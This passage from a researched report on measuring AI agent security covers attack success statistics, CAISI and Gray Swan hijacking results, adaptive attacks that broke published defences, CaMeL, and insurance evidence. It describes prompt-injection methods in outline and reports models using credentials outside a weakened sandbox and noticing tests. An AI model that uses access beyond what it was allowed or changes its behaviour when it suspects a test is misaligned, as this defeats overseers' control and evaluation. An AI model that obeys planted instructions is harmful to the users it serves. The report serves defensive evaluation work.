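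The redesigned assistant never pays in 300 attempts. If the true rate were 1%, a run of 300 failures would still happen about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the test can't comfortably exclude a rate of 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit of 1.3%. *Learning to Inject* (2026), a study of automated prompt injection, reports such limits for its results. Two of its attacks each failed in all 144 cases, with an upper limit of 2.6%.

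Even a 1% success rate leaves the retailer exposed, because a fraudster can send many emails for almost nothing. At that rate, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one refund (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To get the upper limit down to 0.1%, the retailer would have to send about 3,000 test emails without a single payment.

The two tests are good evidence that the redesign helped. If it had made no difference, all six payments would fall in the first batch only about 1.5% of the time. Smaller improvements are much harder to detect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would give a 23% chance. By the same calculation, the retailer would need about 1,800 emails per version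 to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. But it mostly needs an upper limit on its own failure rate, which takes fewer attempts than a comparison.

### New attacks and repeated attempts

All these figures are for one email. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which includes an experiment on how much the choice of attack matters. "Agent hijacking" is the institute's name for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions.

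The testers used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich with simulated tools for office work, travel, Slack messages and banking. An agent is given a legitimate task and, while doing it, encounters planted instructions to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest of these attacks succeeded 11% of the time.

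Red teamers from the US and British institutes then developed attacks specifically for this model. They wrote the attacks using a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on other office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three environments. The model is old now, so these percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The gap between 11% and 81% still matters when reading a test report, because the model was the same in both tests. A low success rate against published attacks may only mean that the developer has seen those attacks too.

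CAISI also looked at five of the attackers' tasks separately. The average success rate was 57%, but some tasks succeeded much more often than others, and the harm varied even more. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to email out the user's five largest files, delete them and send a ransom demand. An average counts both equally, so a report should give the rate for each task.

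The testers then tried each attack 25 times, and the average rose from 57% to 80%.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later competition in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model, so a company can't choose between them by asking whether a model has ever been hijacked. The number of successful attacks is more useful for that choice because it differed sharply between models.

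### Why attempts are rarely independent

The rise from 57% to 80% is smaller than the formula for independent attempts predicts. If each attempt had a 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance, but CAISI's average combined easy tasks with hard ones. For example, if attempts succeeded 71.25% of the time on four tasks and never on a fifth, the average success rate would be 57% for one attempt and 80% for 25. The real pattern was probably less tidy, but some tasks must have stayed difficult however often the testers tried.

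The same problem affects the retailer's 63%. Suppose one wording in ten gets a refund 10% of the time and the other nine never work, for an average of 1%. A fraudster who picks a new wording at random for each of 100 emails has a 63% chance of at least one refund. One who picks a single wording at random and sends it 100 times has only a 10% chance, because nine wordings in ten never work. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats these as separate cases and lets the chance of success vary from one request to another.

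Repeated tests can also contain less information than they seem to. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) points out that when a system is set to always give the same answer to the same input, repeating a request only replays the first result, so 300 identical emails amount to one observation. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents' memory, has a milder version of the problem because it asks several related questions about each test case. It calculates its intervals from whole cases, not individual questions.

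This matters for the red-team plan in which the retailer's testers sent 20 kinds of attack 150 times each. If none of the 3,000 emails succeeds, dividing 3 by 3,000 gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the success rate, but only for that mixture of 20 attacks. The testers have at most 20 observations for judging attacks that nobody tried. Even if the 20 were a random sample of everything a fraudster might think of, the result would be compatible with about 14% of all attacks working to some extent. They aren't a random sample, so the true figure could be higher. After sending each email a few hundred times, the testers would usually learn more from a new kind of attack than from more repetitions.

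A real attacker's attempts also depend on each other. A fraudster learns from the assistant's replies, which improves his chances, but an alert employee may block his account after the third strange email.

### When two rates can be compared

Buyers will want to compare one product's attack success rate with another's. Much of the research on this concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They say the two rates have to estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each test has to measure its quantity accurately.

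One of their examples fails the first condition. An earlier study reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for an older one. It generated 392 answers to each harmful request with its own method and selected the one that scored as most harmful, but generated a single answer with the older method. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the new method could have scored well without being any better.

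Chouldechova and colleagues then sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each, with its settings adjusted to make the answers more random. They found that 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in another study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Anyone who presents a new attack should therefore show that it works better than repeating the plain request.

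The second condition often fails because of the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. If the true success rate is *a*, the expected measured rate is:

measured rate = (share of real successes recognised × *a*) + (share of failures wrongly counted × (1 − *a*))

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that both fail 50% of the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, so the second system looks considerably worse although the two are equally safe. These rates are consistent with a judge that catches 76% of failures on the first system and wrongly flags 16% of its other responses as failures, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

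Judge errors matter even more when successes are rare. If an attack works 1% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but wrongly counts 3% of failures as successes, the measured rate is about 3.9%, and about three quarters of the reported successes are false. The retailer avoids this by counting payments in the test account. Software companies that need to judge whether an answer was harmful have no such record.

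*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the scoring method can change a jailbreak's measured success rate. The researchers tried eight jailbreaks on three fairly small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests. One jailbreak translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when scored by a program that counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when scored by a language model that also checks whether the answer is specific and convincing. The researchers looked at 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

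The number of attempts also affected the results. On one model, a jailbreak that rewrites the request led one that uses a fictional scenario by 32 percentage points, but trailed it by 50 after the researchers changed the number and arrangement of each one's attempts. In another test, they sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. None succeeded on the first attempt, but with 100 answers to each request, the language-model judge counted half of the requests as successes. Nguyen and colleagues warn that part of that increase may be false, because choosing among many answers gives a judge more chances to make a mistake.

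Even an accurate attack success rate can mislead if the agent is bad at its job. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes WASP, a test of web-browsing agents in which attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases. The agents often failed to finish the attacker's task because they weren't capable enough, which WASP's developers call "security by incompetence". That protection disappears when the agent is given a more capable model. The retailer should therefore also measure how often the assistant handles genuine refund requests correctly, because a low attack success rate is very weak evidence of security if the assistant mishandles most of them.

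### Measuring the response

Attack success rates measure how often attacks work, not what happens afterwards. ETSI requires a tested incident plan but sets no time limits, so the retailer has to choose its own measures. Three common ones, the times to detect, contain and restore, can be calculated from the invented incident in which a customer supplied an old tracking number.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
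|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | First fraudulent refund | Finance clerk reports a refund | About 19 days |
| Time to contain | Clerk's report | Incident lead has the refund tool's credential withdrawn | 30 minutes |
| Time to restore | Credential withdrawn | Refund tool returns to service | About 3 days |

The retailer lost $1,130 in those 19 days, or about $60 a day. At that rate, the 30 minutes it took to contain the fraud cost a little over $1, so faster containment would have saved almost nothing. Checking every refund against the courier's records each night could have limited the loss to about a day's worth. Fast containment would matter more in a leak of customer data, because an attacker can copy a whole database in half an hour.

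These times depend on when the clock starts. If the retailer measured containment from when the incident lead declared an incident, the result would be close to zero. Averages also include only the incidents that somebody noticed, so a company that overlooks its slowest frauds will report a misleadingly short time to detect. With one or two incidents a year, listing each one is better than publishing an average. The retailer can also plant a fake mismatched refund and measure how long staff take to find it.

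NIST's guide to choosing security measures, Special Publication 800-55, distinguishes between measures of implementation, effectiveness, efficiency and impact. For the nightly check of refunds, the share of refunds that the software compares with the courier's records would measure implementation. The share of planted mismatches it finds would measure effectiveness, and the hours until it raises an alert would measure efficiency. The money lost to refund fraud would measure impact.

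The first of these is a process measure, because it records whether the retailer carried out a practice. The last is an outcome measure, because it records whether attacks or losses fell. Process measures are cheaper to collect and change as soon as the practice does, so companies tend to have many of them. Fraud losses are closer to what the retailer cares about, but they can fall for reasons unrelated to the check, for example because a fraudster moved on to another shop.

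### Assessment rules that software can run

Another approach is to score a system's controls and use software to work out which attacks they leave open. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) proposes such a method. The method is meant to give two assessors the same result from the same evidence, which is difficult with checklists that rely on personal judgement.

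An assessor first scores up to 62 controls from 0 to 3, using files and records as evidence. For limits on how often a customer may query a model, 0 means no limit, 1 means a fixed limit, 2 means a limit for each customer organisation, and 3 means a limit that adapts to behaviour. A control scores 0 if the assessor finds no evidence of it.

The software then combines the scores using MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of attack techniques, which also lists mitigations for each technique. Some of a mitigation's controls are mandatory, while others are interchangeable. The mitigation's strength is the lower of its weakest mandatory control's score and its strongest interchangeable control's score. A mitigation with mandatory controls scored 3 and 1 therefore gets at most 1.

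Finally, each technique gets a feasibility level from 0 to 3, where 3 is the easiest for an attacker to carry out. If any mitigation that the policy treats as essential has a strength of 0, feasibility is 3. Feasibility is 0 only if all the essential mitigations have a strength of 3 and all the optional ones have a strength of at least 2.

Huang and colleagues checked the rules for logical faults with a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples. It ran 302 searches and found no counterexamples, so the rules are consistent. For example, strengthening a control never makes an attack look easier. This method can't verify that the controls stop attacks, and the researchers ran no attacks. They also state that a feasibility level is not a probability.

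The method was tried on five open-source AI projects and 54 attack techniques. Only 15 of the 62 controls were suitable for assessment from public files, since companies usually keep evidence such as supplier reviews and incident exercises private. The calculation is fully repeatable, but assessors can score the same control differently. Two assessors independently scored the 15 controls for two of the projects and gave the same score in 60% of cases. All but one of the other scores differed by a single level. The exception was vulnerability scanning in KServe, which one assessor scored 0 and the other 2.

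The results also depend on which controls the policy allows to substitute for each other. Under the strictest policy tested, every technique in every project received the highest feasibility level, and strengthening eight controls did not change any of these levels. A company could use the method to track its own progress under a fixed policy, but it could not meaningfully compare its levels with those of a company that uses another policy.

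The retailer could benefit most from the trail of evidence. If the insurer asks why a technique got a 3, the retailer can point to the missing control and the file where the assessor looked for it. The retailer would still need the 300 emails to find out whether the assistant pays.

### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target. The Southampton experiment gives a small example of how this could happen. The researchers added an automated list of software components and an automated code scan to copies of two of the projects. KServe's score for vulnerability scanning rose from 0 to 3. One of its 54 techniques dropped to the lowest feasibility level, while the 19 at the highest level stayed there. These are real improvements if the developers act on what the scan finds, but a company interested only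 in the score could add the same files and ignore every warning.

Testers can easily lower an attack success rate without making the system safer. Suppose they try 20 attacks, sending 150 emails for each. One attack works 40% of the time and the others never work, so 60 of the 3,000 emails succeed, an overall rate of 2%. If the testers add 20 attacks that they know to be useless and try each one 150 times, the rate falls to 1%. Reporting the rate of the most successful attack, in this case 40%, removes the reason to add them.

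A developer could also stop the assistant from proposing any refunds. This would reduce the attack success rate to zero but make the assistant useless, which is another reason to report how many genuine requests it handles correctly. Response times can be distorted too, because staff under pressure to contain incidents quickly may delay declaring one until they know how to stop it.

The best protection is probably to have someone other than the developers choose the attacks and keep some of them secret. A programmer who knows the exact wording of the test emails can write a filter that blocks those emails and little else. But if the testers change every email each time, they can't tell whether a better result comes from a safer assistant or an easier test. The retailer could reuse half of its emails in each test, for comparison, and have an outsider write the other half.

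## What evidence shows that the recommended controls work

The retailer's own tests show how one assistant behaves, but not whether an injection filter is worth buying or whether companies that restrict their agents' permissions lose less money. Three kinds of evidence can inform such choices. In laboratory tests, researchers attack a defence under conditions they control. Field data record breaches, insurance claims or losses at organisations facing real criminals. Expert judgement is what experienced people expect to work, usually because they understand how the attacks unfold.

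| Recommendation | Main evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Input filtering | Laboratory tests | Filters stop known attacks but fail against attackers who adapt |
| Training models against attacks | Laboratory tests | The same pattern, although some newer models resist better |
| Least privilege | Field data from ordinary IT; laboratory tests of agent designs | Fewer insurance claims; a modest loss of usefulness |
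| Human approval | Expert judgement | Sensible in theory, but dependent on what the approver sees |
| Logging | Field data from ordinary IT | Fewer insurance claims where companies also monitor |

The field data come from conventional computer systems, so they apply to the retailer's assistant only by analogy.

### Filters and training against attackers who adapt

Researchers who propose a defence for language models often test it only on a fixed collection of older attacks. These tests give little evidence of how well the defence would withstand an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

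*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to succeed against each defence. Some attacks came from programs that propose a text, test it and revise it based on the result. Others came from an online competition with more than 500 participants. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they checked successful attacks by hand for scoring errors.

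| Type of defence | Example | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text | Above 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Training against attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor | Above 90% |
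| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON, which runs the agent a second time on a dummy task and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On AgentDojo, which CAISI also used, fixed attacks had beaten the two prompt-based defences as little as 1% of the time and MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. A buyer who saw only those figures would have thought the problem nearly solved. On a selection of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants together broke all of them.

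The defences faced different tests, so the rates can't be used to rank products. The attackers in those tests also had an advantage over the retailer's dishonest customer. When the programs attacked a filter, they learned after each attempt how suspicious the filter had rated the text. A customer who emails the retailer learns only what the assistant replies and whether the money arrives, so he would probably need many more attempts.

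Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, and filters are easy to install. But they found that combining several did not solve the problem, and that filters flagged harmless text more often than the other defences did. For the retailer, a false alarm means that a genuine complaint goes unanswered. Buying a filter is reasonable if it is cheap and sends suspicious emails to a person, but having one is no reason to relax the limits on refunds.

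Models trained to resist a set of attacks prepared in advance had a similar weakness, because their resistance did not carry over to new attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that computer vision researchers had already learned this. Training gave image classifiers meaningful protection only when it generated new attacks against the model as it learned, and even then only against the kinds of attack it included.

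### Nearly 2,000 people against 22 models

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, describes a much larger public competition that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents running on 22 leading models, without knowing which model they were attacking. The agents were placed in 44 invented workplaces with simulated tools. The attackers' goals included getting an agent to leak private data or take a forbidden action, such as buying a gun for a 14-year-old. An automated judge scored the attempts first, and experts from the government institutes could settle appeals.

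The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or roughly 3.4%, succeeded. They repeatedly got every model to break its rules. Success rates per user session were higher, presumably because one session could include several attempts.

| Attacker's goal | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential data | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
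| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The last column matters most for agents. An instruction hidden in a document or log entry got an agent to take a forbidden action almost nine times as often as a direct request in the chat. Participants chose their own methods and targets, so part of the difference may reflect which participants used which methods on which targets. But the difference is large and appears for every goal that participants attacked both ways.

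The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With a single attempt, the attacks made the models break between 20% and 60% of the rules tested, and with ten attempts most models approached 100%. These were the best attacks from a month of competition, so the figures overstate what an average attacker could do. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models usually worked on weaker ones too, so a fraudster can reuse attacks that other people developed.

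More capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and scored better on tests of ability, but was not proportionally more resistant to attack. The competition is strong evidence against relying on a model to enforce a company's policy. It provides much less evidence about controls outside the model, because it tested only whether the agent attempted the forbidden action, and a payment system that checks the courier's records could still have blocked it.

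### What AI developers reported in 2026

Figures for newer models come from system cards, in which developers describe their tests of a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports prompt-injection results by the kind of system attacked. According to VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface and reasoned at length, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

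The same model was therefore very safe in one product and quite unsafe in another, so a company that reads only the coding result could badly misjudge an assistant that browses websites. The safeguards helped, but a persistent attacker still succeeded more than half the time.

Later models have improved in some respects. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result to date on Gray Swan's external benchmark for prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct injections rarely worked in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, while attacks that arrived through tools and outside content worked more often. The 2025 competition showed the same pattern.

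OpenAI observed that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, released in November 2026, had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, and it adjusted what the models refuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), judges that this only partly fixed the problem. A company that switches to a newer model therefore can't assume that it will resist every kind of attack as well as the old one did.

Newer models are also more likely to notice that they are being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 stated that they might be in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, a low attack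 success rate in the laboratory may understate the risk in real use, though nobody yet knows by how much. The retailer can reduce the problem by making its test emails and fictional customers look as ordinary as possible.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke all try to prevent a model from being fooled or detect when it has been. An architectural defence instead assumes that the model will sometimes be fooled and uses ordinary software to limit the consequences. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Several of these researchers also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*.

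CaMeL uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists which tools to call and in what order. The second extracts facts from untrusted material, such as an incoming email, but can't call tools. Separate, ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a set of rules before every tool call. A hidden instruction in an email can't add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never receives the email.

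On AgentDojo, the agent completed 77% of its tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Some tasks become impossible because the agent has to read a document before it can know what to do next. The protection works however an attack is worded, so an attacker gains nothing by rephrasing the email, but it relies on the rules and software being correct.

CaMeL would have helped in the invented fraud where a customer supplied an old tracking number. The software would have recorded that the number came from an email, and a rule could have required one from the order database, but someone would have had to think of that rule. CaMeL also assumes that the person making the request is trustworthy. The retailer's requests come from customers, so the retailer would have to write the programs itself, perhaps one for lost parcels and another for returns. A customer could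 still lie about the facts, since the second model cannot check whether a coat arrived.

Limits outside the model also have to prevent the model itself from bypassing them. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, which it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, with no attacker involved. This is a good reason to remove spare credentials from an agent's surroundings, because a model may use them simply to finish its work.

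### Breaches and insurance claims in ordinary IT

Laboratory tests can show that a defence breaks, but not how often criminals would try to break it. For conventional security, *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviews 18 studies that relate security controls to what happened to real organisations. Eleven came from industry, mostly insurers and security firms, and seven from universities. The studies measured different things in different ways, so Woods and Seymour looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top.

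Evidence supports two of the recommended controls. The first is reducing the attack surface (the parts of a system that an outsider can reach), for example by closing unused network ports. The second is installing security updates quickly. One insurer found that companies running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim.

The most useful study for the retailer comes from the insurance broker Marsh, which compared companies' answers to a questionnaire with their later claims.

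| Control | How many times less likely a claim was |
|---|---|
| Hardening (removing or locking down what a system doesn't need) | 5.58 |
| Managing privileged accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring computers and other devices | 2.23 |
| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

Logging and monitoring came fourth of the 11 controls, just behind the monitoring of devices. Hardening and privileged-account controls ranked high, which supports least privilege, though only indirectly. Restricting an agent's refund tool differs from restricting an administrator's password, but both limit what an intruder can do after the first mistake. Email filtering is less comparable to prompt filtering, because prompt filters have to recognise an instruction rather than a known virus or a suspicious link.

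The last row is surprising, because almost all security experts recommend multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). Microsoft found that it reduced the risk of a break-in to an individual account by 99%. Woods and Seymour suggest that organisations lose some of this protection when they introduce multi-factor authentication inconsistently, or that Marsh's larger clients face attackers who can get around it.

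How a company implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one. One study found that companies with backups were no less likely to pay a ransom than companies without them. Companies that could recover their systems paid in 65% of incidents, compared with 84% for those that could not. The same distinction applies to ETSI's logging requirement and to incident plans. IBM found that having and testing an incident plan was among the three factors associated with the largest reductions in data breach costs.

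### Careful firms and the 92% figure

These correlations have a selection problem, because careful companies adopt more controls and also suffer fewer losses for other reasons. In the review, for example, companies with multi-factor authentication paid a ransom in 69% of incidents, compared with 81% for companies without it. A second login step does not restore encrypted files, so the companies that had one probably paid less often because they had better security in general, including a way to recover their files.

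Selection can also bias comparisons against security controls. Banks invest heavily in security but still suffer many attacks, because criminals want the money they hold. Simply comparing banks with organizations that invest less could make the banks' controls look harmful.

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that started in 2014, certifies organisations that have five basic technical controls. The best-known claim for the scheme appears in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* (2024), which Anne W wrote for the NCSC. She reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than uncertified ones. The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies certification. She does not describe the uncertified group or say whether the two groups were similar in size and business.

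The government's overview page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, states the figure as a fact about organisations with the controls. The cybersecurity minister cited it in a speech for the anniversary and concluded that the scheme is working. But certified organisations are unusual, since only about 31,000 of the more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* (2024).

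Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, gives some idea of how certified organisations differ from uncertified ones. Certified organisations thought it very likely that they would have installed the controls anyway, and the evaluators acknowledge that they may be "more predisposed to being cyber secure". Current and former certificate holders rated their worry about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for organisations that had never been certified. Certification may have caused some of that worry, but worried managers are also more likely to apply.

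Selection can make a certificate with no effect look effective if careful firms are more likely to get one. Suppose 1% of careful firms and 4% of careless firms make a claim each year, whether or not they are certified. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 30% of the others are, the claim rates would be 1.3% and 3.1%, and the certificate would appear to prevent 58% of claims.

A reduction of 92% is harder to attribute to selection alone, because the uncertified group would need at least 12.5 times the underlying risk of the certified group. Differences in company size could account for part of that, because large companies make more claims. Firms that got their insurance free with a certificate may also forget they have it and so not claim. The scheme probably does reduce losses, but we can't tell by how much from this figure.

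An older method avoids selection but is less realistic. Woods and Seymour describe a study in which researchers invented four companies and drew 200 known vulnerabilities at random. Of the 137 that affected the companies, the Cyber Essentials controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5%. The researchers assumed that the companies installed updates promptly, which many real companies don't. Attackers also don't choose vulnerabilities at random, and only about 5% of vulnerabilities are ever exploited.

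### What is missing for AI systems

No comparable field study of AI-specific controls seems to exist. Woods and Seymour report nothing on prompt filters, limits on agents' tools or human approval of an agent's actions. The closest result in their review concerns security monitoring that uses machine learning to defend ordinary systems rather than AI systems. OWASP used thousands of incidents to rank risks in its 2026 list, but incident counts don't show whether companies with a given control had fewer incidents.

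An insurer could start to fill the gap at fairly low cost by asking applicants whether an agent can make payments, who approves them and which actions the software blocks, and then comparing the answers with later claims, as Marsh did. Differences in how careful firms are would still distort the comparison, though less so if the insurer compared companies of similar size that run similar agents. Woods and Seymour recommend that governments collect and publish data on incidents, since laws that made companies disclose breaches produced much of the data that academics now use.

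Laboratory research has gaps too. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorted 116 papers into 28 categories by which part of an agent an attack targets and how long the attack takes to have an effect. Seven categories contained no published defence, although three of them contained documented attacks. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that persist across sessions or lie dormant in a model's weights. The lack of benchmarks is the firmer finding, because a few of the seven categories might contain a defence after all. Chu sorted the papers alone and does not claim that the count in any category is more precise than plus or minus one paper.

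A customer's email might enter the retailer's document store in March and influence an answer in May. Chu cites a 2025 attack in which users planted false entries in an agent's memory through ordinary queries, with a success rate of 98.2%. Keeping customers' emails out of the store blocks this route, but the retailer has no standard test to confirm that it has found the others.

The retailer has to rely mostly on expert judgement about whether human approval works. OWASP and the agencies' 2026 guide for agents both recommend it, but neither gives figures on how often an agent's explanation misleads the approver. The retailer would get better evidence about its own approvers from the staff review in its red-team plan than from any guide.

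### Claims that no observation could refute

In *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley raised a more basic objection to expert advice. He argued that no evidence can refute the claim that a system without a certain control is insecure. Refuting it would require proof that some system lacking the control is secure. A break-in proves that a system is insecure, but no observation can prove that it is secure, since the next attack might work.

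The opposite claim, that a control is enough to make a system secure, is easy to refute, and Nasr and colleagues refuted it for 12 defences. Herley concludes that security advice can only accumulate, because a new attack is a reason to add a control but nothing that happens can be a reason to remove one. There is also no principled way to rank the controls, since each is supposedly essential. The 2026 guide for agents, which lists 108 life-cycle practices without ranking them, fits this description rather well.

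Claims about a named attacker, a stated goal and a measurable rate can be tested and found false, so they should replace claims about security in general. In Marsh's data, for example, multi-factor authentication could have ranked first among the 11 controls, but it ranked last. The retailer could claim that, without its check of the courier's records, at least 2% of the fraudulent emails in its test set would produce a refund. To test this, it can switch off the check in a test copy and send 300 emails drawn at random from that set. If none produces a refund, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because a 2% rate would produce no refunds in only about one in 400 such tests.

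Herley's critics shouldn't overlook that a narrow claim may not apply to the attacks a buyer faces. MetaSecAlign stopped 98% of a fixed set of attacks, but that figure doesn't show how well it would stop new ones. A claim is useful to a buyer only if the attacker it names resembles the one the buyer expects. The retailer expects a customer with months to experiment, so its test set should include emails by people who have studied the assistant's defences, as well as emails that circulated last year.

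## How recommendations become outdated

Emails that fooled an AI assistant last year may not fool this year's model, so test sets and the guidance behind them have to be updated. Most guides take more than a few months to write, but in June 2026 the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years", according to Happy Mag's *Five Eyes warns AI-powered cyber attacks could be just months away*.

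A recommendation can age in five ways.

| What happens | Documented case |
|---|---|
| Attackers do something the guide omits | Attacks that use up a company's budget for AI, which allied agencies addressed in October 2026 |
| Someone breaks a recommended defence | SHA-1, a standard algorithm for computing hashes, which researchers broke in February 2017 |
| The systems change | ETSI's 2025 standard, which has no definition of an agent |
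| A time limit becomes too slow | US patching deadlines, which CISA cut to three days in June 2026 |
| References, institutions or names change | ETSI's citation of an old edition of NIST's attack taxonomy |

### Attacks missing from a guide

Companies that rent a language model usually pay by the token, a fragment of text such as a short word or part of a longer one. An attacker can therefore cost a company money just by making its model process and generate a lot of text.

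In October 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its US, British, Australian and New Zealand counterparts published *Managing AI Token Consumption for Operational Resilience*. The agencies distinguish two attacks (ExecutiveGov, 2026). In a denial-of-tokens attack, someone uses up an organisation's token supply or triggers its rate limits, so that legitimate users can't get an answer. A denial-of-wallet attack targets the organisation's budget, for instance with complex queries or with loops that make a model repeatedly process its own output.

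Suppose the retailer buys 200 million tokens a month, enough for 50,000 ordinary emails at 4,000 tokens each. An attacker sends 100,000-token emails. If the assistant takes five steps to answer each one and rereads the whole text at every step, each email uses 500,000 tokens, so 400 emails exhaust the month's supply. The agencies point out that agents often reprocess earlier content in this way. The retailer's refund checks wouldn't help, because the attacker doesn't ask for a refund.

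ETSI's standard wouldn't help much either. Provision 5.2.2-2 gives query rate limits as an example of a control, but it applies to developers that offer outsiders an interface to their model, and its stated aim is to hinder reverse engineering and poisoning. A retailer could meet every requirement in the standard without setting a spending limit.

The agencies recommend sending token-use data to the organisation's security monitoring, since a sudden rise may also mean that someone is extracting data. They also suggest ranking uses of AI in three tiers so that the organisation can slow the last tier when demand peaks: cyber defence and incident response first, core business functions second, and routine work such as drafting emails last. The retailer would need to adapt this ranking because answering emails is the assistant's whole job. It would also do better to limit message length and the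 tokens each sender can use than to set one monthly cap for everyone, because a single cap would limit the bill but still let an attacker shut the assistant down by using up the allowance.

These attacks were already known in October 2026, since OWASP had included denial of wallet in the list of risks it published in November 2024.

### How long official guidance takes to catch up

The delay is easier to judge for attacks with a clear public starting point. In September 2022 Riley Goodside, a data scientist, demonstrated prompt injection on Twitter by getting GPT-3 to ignore its instructions to translate a sentence. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zexuan Zhong and colleagues, October 2023) showed that a small number of planted passages could get into the search results for many unrelated questions. In April 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs attacked the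 Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. The firm hid an instruction in the description of a tool that adds two numbers, which made an agent hand over the user's private keys.

| Attack | Public demonstration | OWASP list | Government guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
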